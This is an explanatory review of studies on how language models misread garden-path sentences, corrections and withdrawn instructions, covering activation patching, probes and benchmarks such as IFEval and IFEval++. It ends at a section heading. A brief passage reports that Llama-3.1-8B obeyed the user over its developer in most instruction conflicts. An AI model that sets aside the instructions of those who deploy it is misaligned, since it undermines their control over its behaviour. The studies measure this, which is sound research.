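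The last check used DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew the boy washing the dog. When the clauses were reversed, it drew him washing himself. The researchers sorted the images by hand and found more pictures of the misreading for garden-path sentences than for reversed ones, with a larger difference for verbs like "wash". Pictures of hunters are less informative than pictures of boys washing, because an illustrator drawing a man hunting must decide what he is hunting and may well choose the deer already in the scene.

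### GPT-5 and other garden paths

The team's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), covers 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence, four of them garden paths. The newest model was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and none were Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI's reasoning models always reason before answering, so the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort. The table shows how often people and GPT-5 gave the wrong answer.

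| Garden-path sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, no garden path | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 86.7% | 68% | 73% | 13% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 70.3% | 55% | 47% | 8% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 81.5% | 55% | 20% | 19% |
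| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 58.3% | 35% | 2% | 6% |

The sentences about the chef and the soldiers are the best evidence that GPT-5 misread something. Its errors almost vanished when the chef sentence became "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime". The sentence about the lights is weaker evidence, because someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights, and GPT-5 answered yes nearly as often when the word "that" removed the ambiguity. Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, GPT-5's error rate at low effort was 53%, and the garden path accounted for about 18 points of that, or roughly a third of the errors.

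High reasoning effort removed most errors of every kind, including those that were probably inferences, but this was not typical. Reasoning added 21 points to o3's accuracy on the sentences about hunting and similar events but only 2 to o4-mini's. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 28% to 1% when it reasoned first.

GPT-5 did far better on sentences that strain memory. People answered 32.3% of questions correctly about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", while GPT-5 answered 98% correctly even at low effort. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models have an advantage when a reader must hold many words in mind, but not when a reader must discard a reading. The table gives a reason for caution, because many of the questions about garden paths also invite a guess, while the questions about the teacher and the student do not.

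### Replacing what is written with what is likely

One sentence in the follow-up causes misreadings without a garden path. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like a warning to take every head injury seriously, but it literally means that you can ignore any head injury, however trivial. Asked "Can you ignore head injuries?", only 28% of people gave the literal answer, yes. GPT-4o gave the literal answer for 32% of such sentences, o3 for 64% and GPT-5 for 83%. o3's errors clearly came from the confusing wording, because it got every question right when the sentence was "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", which is just as odd but easier to work out.

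Cai and colleagues found a similar tendency in the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. It took the daughter to be the recipient 92% of the time after sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter", but 56% of the time after sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People also repair the first kind of sentence more readily, probably because a writer is more likely to leave out "to" than to add it by mistake. Repairing an instruction in this way helps if the odd wording is a mistake but does harm if the writer meant it. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the literal meaning and rejected it or never worked it out.

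The good-enough account predicts that readers rely on such shortcuts more when a task burdens their memory. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, tested this on people and on 24 small versions of BERT. Their 7,680 items included plausible sentences ("The boy kicked the ball") and implausible ones with the nouns swapped. The sentences appeared alone or joined to one or two others. People read the text and, after it disappeared, answered a question such as "Did the boy kick the ball?" The models had to judge whether a second sentence followed from the first.

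People answered correctly 86.6% of the time. Their accuracy stayed near the maximum when the correct answer was yes, but when it was no, accuracy fell from 86.9% with one sentence to 67.3% with three. Apparently they tended to say yes whenever the question repeated the words they had read. Whether the event was plausible made almost no difference (87.9% against 85.4%), which is some evidence against the idea that readers replace unlikely events with likely ones.

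The best BERT model gave the same answer as the majority of people on 74.3% of items, and several smaller versions came within a few points. Asami and Sugawara conclude that a shallow network is enough for human-like shallow reading. Like people, BERT did very well when the answer was yes. But when the answer was no and the sentence had three nouns, as in "The boy gave the apple to the girl", it was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for people. Training on 800 more examples like these raised the overall match to 84.3%, so gaps in the training data probably explain much of this failure.

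### Wrong details that go unnoticed

People also overlook words that contradict what they know. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Instructions can contain the same kind of mistake. A user might ask for changes to "the contract we signed in May" when the only contract dates from March.

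In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tried 50 new questions of this type. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they asked it in a new session where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then placed the church in Barcelona. They later extended the paper to GPT-4.

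One version of GPT-3 fell for the mistake in 72% of the questions and noticed it in 18%. ChatGPT noticed it in 74% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. People noticed it in 26%, though the researchers describe the knowledge check only for models. Adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" to the prompt raised GPT-3's rate to 54%, so it had missed many mistakes that it was able to find.

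Cai and colleagues got much worse results from ChatGPT at about the same time. They asked questions such as in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, and told the model to reply "wrong" if it noticed an error. It did so for 13% of these questions, and for 17% when the wrong word was less similar to the right one, such as "mouse". It never did so when the question correctly called Snoopy a dog. Hagendorff and colleagues used different questions and accepted any reply that corrected the mistake, while Cai and colleagues required the word "wrong", so a single semantic illusion rate for a model means little.

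In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave the term a wider meaning that doesn't require a mistake in the question. Suppose a model answers a prompt incorrectly and without expressing doubt. The researchers then try a set $V$ of other conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different settings for choosing words. The error is a semantic illusion if at least one of them works:

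$$\exists\, c \in V:\ \text{the model's answer under } c \text{ is correct}$$

If no paraphrase works and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. Trying more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the label depends partly on how many one tries. About ten paraphrases gave fairly stable labels.

On trivia questions, 62% of the errors of two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were semantic illusions in this sense. The distinction is useful for correcting errors, since a group of existing methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. It is weaker evidence about reading. When a paraphrase produces the right answer, the model may have misread the original question, or it may have understood both versions and recalled the fact only for the paraphrase. Similarly, if rewording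 an instruction makes a failure go away, the wording mattered, but the model did not necessarily misread the original.

### Familiar interpretations in the models of 2026

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 236 open questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Experts gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points by comparing it with an ideal answer. The 17 models tested include Claude Fable 5, which earned 72.3% of the possible points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (64.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59.9%).

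The models did particularly badly on 20 questions in a category that includes misleading premises and deliberately altered wording, averaging 25.4%. One question quotes a speech by Othello and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello makes the speech before he has any suspicions, and it expresses only love. Another question quotes a passage from Kant with the word "genome" inserted.

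Foster and colleagues describe a recurring error in which models offered a familiar interpretation without paying close attention to the words. In one logic problem, the argument moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Of the 17 answers, 13 earned only partial credit, and models often recognised the standard form of argument but did not explain the change of tense. GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers to reworded versions of the questions. Those in the misleading category scored 85.1% for relevance but 22.4% for covering what the ideal answer required, so a user who skimmed them might well have thought them good.

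These averages understate how well the strongest models did, because they include small models and two models that had no training as assistants and each scored below 3% overall. On textual questions, the broad category that includes the misleading ones, the three commercial models received full credit on 52.5% of the points the experts checked, and the open models trained as assistants received it on 27.4%. A low score can also mean that a model lacked the background knowledge or noticed the problem without mentioning it. Unlike Hagendorff and colleagues, the LALA researchers did not ask a follow-up question after each failure to check whether the model knew the relevant fact.

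Some of the failures are gap-filling rather than misreading, because the model settles a question that the text leaves open. In one exchange, a speaker announces a long backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." That could mean "tell me the story" or "leave it out", and full credit required both readings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the reply as an invitation and mentioned the other meaning only to dismiss it. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, took it as a refusal and described the listener as impatient.

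## Traces of the rejected reading inside the model

Ding's main experiments used a method psychologists call priming. Ding gave each model a garden-path sentence followed by the start of an unrelated sentence, and measured how the first changed the model's predictions for the second. The design follows Van Gompel's experiment, in which people who had just read a garden-path sentence were more likely to use an object with the next verb they produced. Ding also asked some models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", but such a question suggests the wrong reading and encourages guessing.

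All 24 models are open. They range from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-70B. The newest are from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, released in 2025.

### Measuring the residue

Suppose the second sentence starts with "While the nurse washed" and goes on to mention a baby. A comma after "baby" makes the baby the one being washed. A comma after "washed" makes the baby the start of a new clause. Ding compares the probabilities that the model gives to these two strings, which contain the same words:

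$$L=\log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

The higher $L$ is, the more the model favors reading "the baby" as an object. $L$ uses the natural logarithm and is measured in nats, so a rise of 0.69 nats doubles the odds.

$L$ might rise after a garden-path sentence for reasons that have nothing to do with a misreading. The sentence lacks a comma that most writers would put in, so the model may expect this writer to leave out the next one too. It also contains "hunted", a verb that often takes an object. To remove both influences, Ding uses four versions of each first sentence:

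| Label | First sentence | Comma | Verb can take an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | No | Yes |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | Yes |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No | No |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | No |

Only GP leads a reader to take the deer as an object and then give that up. The residue is what remains of its effect once the other three have accounted for the comma and the verb:

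$$\text{residue}=(L_{GP}-L_{NB})-(L_{CUE}-L_{NC})$$

In an example with invented numbers, $L$ is 2.0 after GP, 0.9 after NB, 0.5 after CUE and 0.1 after NC. Without a comma, changing "slept" to "hunted" raises $L$ by 1.1. With a comma, which should prevent the misreading, the same change raises $L$ by 0.4. The residue is the difference, 0.7 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of an object.

For scale, Ding also calculated the same contrast with GP replaced by "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer.

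### How large it is

In the main experiment, Ding took 93 sets of first sentences and followed each sentence with about 80 to 90 different second sentences that shared no content words with it. Across 22 models, the residue averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This is 76% of the effect of a sentence with a real object. The residue was positive in every model and clearly above zero in all but the small Pythia-160M.

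The size depends a good deal on the sentences. On 48 further sets, which Ding set aside until the analysis was final, the median was 0.36 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. On the original sentences of Christianson and colleagues, it was 1.05 nats, which multiplies the odds by almost 3.

A change in the probability of a comma may not affect the text a user sees, so Ding had 12 models write their own endings for fragments such as "While the nurse washed". In the same four-way comparison, the garden path raised the share of endings with an object by an average of 5 percentage points, and the share rose in 11 of the 12 models.

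Van Gompel's study had simply compared the versions with and without a comma, which would have given the opposite result for many of the models. In Llama-3.1-70B, objects were 17.6 points less common after the garden path than after the version with a comma, because models also imitate what they have just read. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of a model's continuations were also garden-path sentences without a comma, in which the verb has no object. With these continuations left out, all 12 models wrote more objects after the garden path, by a median of 10 points.

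### Commas and repeated strings

The four-way comparison may not rule out every punctuation habit. A model might infer that this writer leaves out commas specifically after verbs like "hunted". Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which lacks the comma but can't mislead for long, because "they" is never an object. If this habit fully explained the residue, this sentence would have the same effect as the garden path. Instead, the garden path's effect was 0.47 nats larger across all 22 models combined, about two thirds of the original residue, and it was larger in each model.

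The words "hunted the deer" might also favour "washed the baby" because the two strings look alike. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same string, but the deer cannot be the object of "hunted" there. This sentence left only 12% as much residue as the garden path in the median model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over 50% in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In these stronger models, part of the apparent lasting misreading of the whole sentence may come from three adjacent words.

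Ding also tried a milder garden path, "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", where "the solution" at first looks like what the student forgot. The residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats. This is weak evidence about whether mild misreadings fade faster, because Ding measured the effect on sentences of a different type (the nurse and the baby), where even a real object in the first sentence had an effect of only 0.03 to 0.20 nats.

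### An adaptation towards the right reading

Models also learn something from the correction. Ding measured this by the probability a model assigned to "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". That probability should be lower if the model is still biased towards giving verbs like "washed" an object, and higher if it has just learned from the first sentence that such verbs can go without one.

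On this measure the residue was close to zero on average (0.05 nats), but it was clearly positive in five models and clearly negative in four. Ding attributes the small average to two effects that nearly cancel out. When a model had given a higher probability to an object after "hunted", it also gave a higher probability to one in the later sentence, but when it had given "ran" a lower probability, it gave "cried" a higher one.

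Ding tested the second relation directly by keeping each first sentence the same up to "the deer" and varying only what came next. This kept the misreading equally strong while the correction became more or less surprising. In three models, more surprising corrections made the later garden path easier. In two others they made almost no difference, and the earlier analysis had found no relation in those two either.

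A model can thus adapt to sentences of this kind and still keep traces of its first reading. The adaptation mainly affects how it reads new text, while the traces mainly affect its writing, making it more likely to write as if the first reading had been right.

### Where the rejected reading sits

Later text can draw on the states for "the deer", which the model computed before it reached "ran", or on the newer ones for "ran into the woods". To find out which of them carry the residue, Ding used activation patching, which means replacing a model's internal states at chosen words with states from another input:

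1. Run the model on the version with a comma, where the deer is the subject from the start, and save the states for "the deer" at every layer.
2. Run the model on the garden-path sentence, but put the saved states in place of its own at "the deer".
3. Let the model compute "ran into the woods" again on that basis.
4. Give it the sentence about the nurse and measure $L$. At "the deer" it now sees the replacement states, and everywhere else it sees the original ones.
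5. Repeat the measurement the other way round, with the original states at "the deer" and the recomputed ones at "ran into the woods".

The saved states might also carry information about the comma, so Ding made the same swaps in the sentences with "slept" and subtracted their effect. The table gives the share of the residue that remained in five of the nine models.

| Model | "the deer" replaced | "ran into the woods" replaced |
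|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, replacing the states of two words removed almost all of the residue, though the estimates are imprecise and up to about a fifth could have remained. Replacing the later states nearly doubled the residue, which is consistent with those states carrying the adaptation, because adaptation has the opposite effect to the residue. Replacing the later states also increased the residue measured by surprisal at "cried" in all nine models, which supports the same conclusion.

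The results are less clear for the smaller models. "The deer" mattered more than "ran into the woods" in all of them, but in Qwen3-8B-Base, the newest of the nine, 71% of the residue remained after the swap. The residue's other sources are unknown.

Two more swaps rule out simple explanations. Replacing the states for "the deer" with those from a copy of the garden-path sentence that began with "It was a quiet morning" left 70% to 111% of the residue in place, so inserting states from another sentence isn't enough to remove it. States from the "slept" sentence without a comma removed more than half of the residue in all seven models tested, so the comma is not responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so the rejected reading reaches later text through the lower and middle layers.

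These results fit Slattery and colleagues' account of human readers, who seem to build the right structure without discarding the old one. In the model, the two readings even occupy separate places. If the sentence were repeated, the states for the first copy would stay the same, and the model would compute new states for the second copy with the first as context.

### Both readings from the start

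The right reading may be present in the model before the correction arrives. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined the internal states of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, as it read fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". They used sparse autoencoders, which split these states into thousands of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, so people can often tell what a given one responds to. Some features responded to objects and others to subjects of a new clause.

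Features for both readings were active at "the bill", where both are still possible. When the researchers turned off the features for the object reading and turned up those for the subject reading, the model changed its prediction from a comma to "was", as expected if it uses these features to choose between the readings. Changing random features had no such effect. The features they found account for only part of the model's behaviour.

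A model may therefore reanalyze a sentence by shifting weight between two existing structures rather than by discarding one and building another. That would help explain why the rejected reading doesn't disappear, but Hanna and Mueller did not study most of the models Ding used, and they did not look for later effects on new sentences.

Psycholinguists have wondered whether this ability to keep several readings open explains another difference between people and models. People slow down by more than 300 milliseconds over the words that reveal the misreading in sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". The probabilities GPT-2 assigns to those words predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested the idea on 20 small models that build explicit sentence structures and can be set to track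 anywhere from 1 to 1,000 of them at once.

Models that kept fewer structures generally predicted longer delays, but these were still far shorter than the human delay, even when the researchers deleted every structure that fitted the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprise alone cannot account for the human delay and that a separate process, such as reanalysis, probably adds to it. However, Ding cites work by Yoshida and colleagues (2026) in which specially trained models do predict delays of human size. Either way, low surprise at "ran" is not evidence that a model has repaired its reading.

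### Right answers and residue

In the ten models that could answer simple control questions, Ding found that the sentences that left the most residue did not tend to produce the most wrong answers to "Did the man hunt the deer?" Noise is unlikely to explain this, because each measure gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half (reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.98).

Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2B questions about garden-path sentences, and it answered 71% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the type of sentence. They compared the features that shaped the model's predictions while it read the sentences with those that shaped its answers. The overlap was 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other. Many of the features behind the answers were unrelated to grammar and made "yes" or "no" more likely. One kind, for example, was active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

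So neither test can replace the other. The high error rates that Amouyal and colleagues found for some models are not evidence of a large residue, and a model that does well on their questions could still have one.

### Corrections and withdrawn instructions

People correct their instructions more often than they write garden-path sentences. Ding's closest test to this used 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then gave the model "To confirm, the meeting is on" and compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday". In a control text, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so that "Thursday" appeared just as often.

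In eight of nine models, the old value still shifted the prediction towards itself by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, making the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" roughly 2 to 10 times as high as in the control. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction made "Thursday" less likely than in the control.

A pull of this size wouldn't necessarily make the model output "Thursday". If "Monday" were 1,000 times as likely as "Thursday" in the control (an invented figure), a tenfold pull would still leave it 100 times as likely. The risk is greater when the model is unsure for other reasons or must apply the value many times.

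Ding traced how the old value reached the answer by blocking attention between chosen words. In six models, blocking attention from the answer to the statement about Thursday made no difference. The old value stopped influencing the answer only when no later word could attend to that statement. The later words, including those of the correction, had evidently picked up the old value and passed it on. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew on the old statement directly, much as later text draws on "the deer".

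Appending a correction is therefore a weaker remedy than removing the old text. A correction adds new states to the context but leaves the old ones in place, and in some models it also helps carry the old value forward. If the user deletes the sentence about Thursday and runs the model again, neither the old states nor the correction can carry that value forward. Ding did not test deletion itself, but the control comes close because it never gives the meeting a wrong day.

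Evidence from instructions that a model had to carry out points in a similar direction. In *StateWise*, users set rules about the form of the answer, such as writing in capitals, and later withdrew some of them. Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, still applied 13% of the withdrawn rules, counting only rules that an answer would rarely satisfy by chance. The researchers then supplied a correct list of the rules with each request. The rate was about the same, at 15%, when the list contained only the rules in force, but rose to 38% when it also named the withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them. The increase is a good reason not to repeat an old rule to cancel it. It is less direct evidence about whether the model deletes withdrawn rules, since the longer list mentions them again.

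For closed models, the nearest evidence comes from memory tests. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories ("visual art: Pollock", later "visual art: Basquiat") and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the updates increased, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

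Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. Average accuracy was 94% when each category had three values in turn and 3% when it had 300. Model size did not predict the overall score, which combines all levels of difficulty and can reach about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 22.

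The 94% figure is more relevant to everyday use, where a user might change a date twice but not 300 times. The old values in these tests were correct when the model read them and later went out of date, so they were never misreadings. The errors show that the model has trouble picking the latest of many similar items.

Traces of a replaced instruction sometimes appear in newer models' finished work. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5, on writing tasks in English and Chinese. A user first asked for a document based on one approach, then told the model to use a different one and produce a standalone document. For example, a guide for developers might have to switch from persistent logins to checking each request on the server. Of the 2,388 responses that fully adopted the new approach, 472 (about 20%) still showed traces of the old one,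 423 of them in a contrast such as "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach".

Readers of the guide have never heard of the earlier approach, so the contrast with it is a flaw, and checking only whether the guide used the new approach would miss it. But the contrast is not clearly residue in Ding's sense, because the model may mention the earlier approach on purpose to help a user who knows the history. The background material also described an option that fitted the earlier approach, even in conversations where the user had never asked for it. Chu does not treat the differences between those conversations and the others as proof of cause.

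### Predictions that failed

Ding wrote down the predictions for each confirmatory experiment before collecting its data and reported every outcome. Several predictions failed:

- On the 48 new sets of sentences, a stronger expectation of an object went with more residue on the surprise measure in only 6 of 15 models.
- For sentences like the one about the student and the solution, neither the expectation of an object nor the surprise at the correction had the predicted effect (1 of 5 models and 0 of 4).
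- For a third type of garden path ("The woman brought the mail was …"), surprise had the predicted effect in 6 of 9 models, but the expectation of an object had it in none of 8.
- Ding tried to strengthen the misreading with an opening sentence such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn". This did not reliably make the models expect an object after "hunted", so the experiment could not test what it was meant to test.
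- In the test with the meeting, Ding replaced the states of the old statement with states computed after the word "Mistake:". This should have weakened the pull, but it left most of it in place.

The last of these matters most for instructions because it suggests that even warning a model in advance may do little to change how it stores a wrong statement. Given the failures on other types of sentence, the account of two opposing effects is well supported only for sentences like the one about the hunter.

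Ding also chose the residue formula after looking at results from the first two models, but it then worked on new sentences and in 20 more models, so its success was probably not luck. The study's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. All the sentences were in English, and the study could not include closed models because it needed exact probabilities and access to internal states. Even the models trained as assistants received plain text to continue, without the format that marks a user's request, and none of them carried out an instruction. It is therefore still unknown whether residue ever leads an assistant to do the wrong thing.

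### What probes can show about instructions

A linear probe might show from a model's internal states how it has understood an instruction, before it acts. Ding trained a probe to tell nouns that are objects from nouns that are subjects, using only sentences without a comma after the verb. The probe then sorted nouns that did follow a comma with 96% to 99% accuracy in seven models, so it had found something more general than punctuation. But when Ding shifted the states of "the deer" along the direction that the probe had found, only three of the seven models lost more of the residue than they did after a shift in a random direction. The models therefore did not rely on that one direction alone.

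Finding traces of a rejected reading of an instruction requires knowing where in the model to look. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. They used pairs of tasks with the same input, such as naming an animal's typical colour and saying whether it can fly. They replaced the instruction with filler, leaving only the animal, and pasted in the states that another run had computed at the instruction's final punctuation mark. This moved the right answer up in the model's ranking. Pasting in the states of two layers together had the greatest effect, which was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

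The model thus forms a compact version of the instruction before it sees the material to work on. If it misreads the instruction, this version may already contain the mistake. Models without instruction training also formed compact versions, but they used them to choose how to process the input only after that training. A model can therefore represent the right instruction and still not follow it, as also happens when it overrides an instruction.

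The researchers used 200 rewordings of each instruction and found that the model's states clustered by task. This is limited evidence of understanding, because nearly all rewordings of the question about flying will mention flying. The states could cluster by topic even if the model had the meaning of an instruction wrong.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study conflicts between instructions, such as when a developer asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the developer in only 10% of such conflicts, although it followed either kind of instruction more than 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. Using the model's internal states at the last word of the prompt, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes.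 A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style of the wording reached 80%, so the internal states improved accuracy by 17 points over that baseline, compared with 47 points over chance.

The researchers then tried to change the outcome in four of these conflicts by adding a probe's direction to the model's states. The direction that best separated the outcomes increased how often the model obeyed the developer only from 13% to 16%. An average of four other probes, each trained on one conflict, increased it to 53%. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe detects. This probe also predicts which instruction will win, which doesn't show how well the model understood the losing one.

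A probe can be perfectly accurate without detecting the property it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal states of Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, and it was right 100% of the time. However, each kind came from a different set of exam-style questions, with its own vocabulary and layout. When the researchers removed from the states whatever could be predicted from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance.

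Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format. Their design can't quite establish that, because each kind of reasoning had exactly one source, so removing the source also removed the answer the probe was supposed to find. But it does show that the probe's 100% score was not evidence of different kinds of reasoning.

To probe for misread instructions, one would have to keep the wording and format the same while changing the meaning. "Before you save the old version has to go" would work. One could train the probe on versions whose punctuation makes the meaning clear, then apply it to the version without a comma. One could then swap the states of "the old version", as Ding did with "the deer", to see whether the assistant stops making a backup.

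## Instruction-following tests and what a pass shows

Instruction-following tests require models to carry out instructions, which Ding's experiments did not, but most examine only the finished output. A score is therefore evidence of how a model read its instructions only if a misreading would have changed the output in a way the test can detect.

### What a program can check

Many tests use constraints that a short program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known of these tests, IFEval. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a reply in capital letters. One prompt asks for a blog post on "the best way to get a good night's sleep with at least 400 words". To score a reply $y$, the program counts its words:

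$$\text{followed}(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ has at least 400 words}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The test checks only whether the response has at least 400 words. Grammatically, "with at least 400 words" could modify "sleep", as if reading 400 words at bedtime were part of the method. A model that took it that way would still pass if it wrote a long enough post about bedtime reading. A model that wrote 400 words on an unrelated topic, such as tax, would also pass.

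Zhou and colleagues include a milder case among their examples of success. The prompt tells the model to repeat the request and then write "a funny name" for a new time zone. The model repeats the request and gives five names, and it passes because the program checks only the repetition.

A program can also reject a reply that does follow the instruction. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last five words in bold, the program finds no match because of the added asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, which also accepts a reply if it passes without its asterisks, its first line or its last line. They warn that this score accepts some replies that don't follow the instruction, since a reply that is slightly too long may pass once the program drops a line. The choice of score made little difference for GPT-4, which met every constraint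 in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

Some developers have added their own conditions. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, describes an IFEval-style test that gives no credit for a reply that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. These conditions would not exclude a fluent post about bedtime reading.

### The same request in ten versions

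By 2025, GPT-5 passed 95.9% of IFEval's prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models score as well when a request changes slightly. Its benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine "cousins" to each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add another constraint that the scoring program ignores, and three change the original constraint or the task, for example by asking for "around 450 words" instead of at least 400.

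Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes all $k$ versions:

$$\text{reliable@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if all } k \text{ replies pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model writes ten posts about sleep. Nine pass, but the one that should have around 450 words is far too long. The model's ordinary accuracy on the ten prompts is 90%, but its reliable@10 is 0. The benchmark averages reliable@10 over all 541 sets.

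Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and GPT-5 did best. The table shows how often four of the models passed every version in a group, including the original prompt.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 added constraints | With 3 changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
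| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

When models had to pass all ten versions of a prompt instead of just one, GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% of its original value, the smallest drop of any model, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell by 61.8%, the largest. Some drop is inevitable, because passing ten times is harder than passing once. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time ($0.959^{10}\approx 0.66$). It did better than that, so its failures must be concentrated in certain sets of prompts.

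The rewordings come closest to testing how a model reads instructions, because they change the words but not the task. They also lowered scores the least. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points, and some of that may be chance, since a model that often lands near a word limit will sometimes miss it whatever the wording. Running the original prompt four times would show how much of the loss is unrelated to the wording.

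A smaller experiment suggests that many failures come from trouble carrying out an instruction, not from misreading it. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and gave each to Qwen3-8B with 76 different lengths and three kinds of limit ("at least", "at most" and "around"). Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail. The model probably understood the limit but had trouble writing to it, since it would be unlikely to understand 600 but misread 610.

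Repeated attempts also helped a great deal. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook Llama-3.3-70B's single attempts when they could try each prompt three times and needed only one passing reply. A model with a firmly wrong reading should keep failing. However, the same program selected and scored the replies, so repeated attempts can't remove a misreading that the program doesn't detect.

As with human readers, the models' confidence poorly predicted their success. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rate, from 0 to 9, how sure they were that they would follow a prompt. The ratings separated successes from failures hardly better than chance (0.55 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A linear probe on the models' internal states at the end of the prompt reached 0.76 for both. The outcome is therefore partly predictable before the model starts writing, though the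 probe may only have learned which constraints are hard.

None of this helps detect a misreading if the reply still has the feature being checked. A model that wrote about bedtime reading all ten times could get full marks. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ checks whether the reply does the task itself.

### Instructions that go against habit

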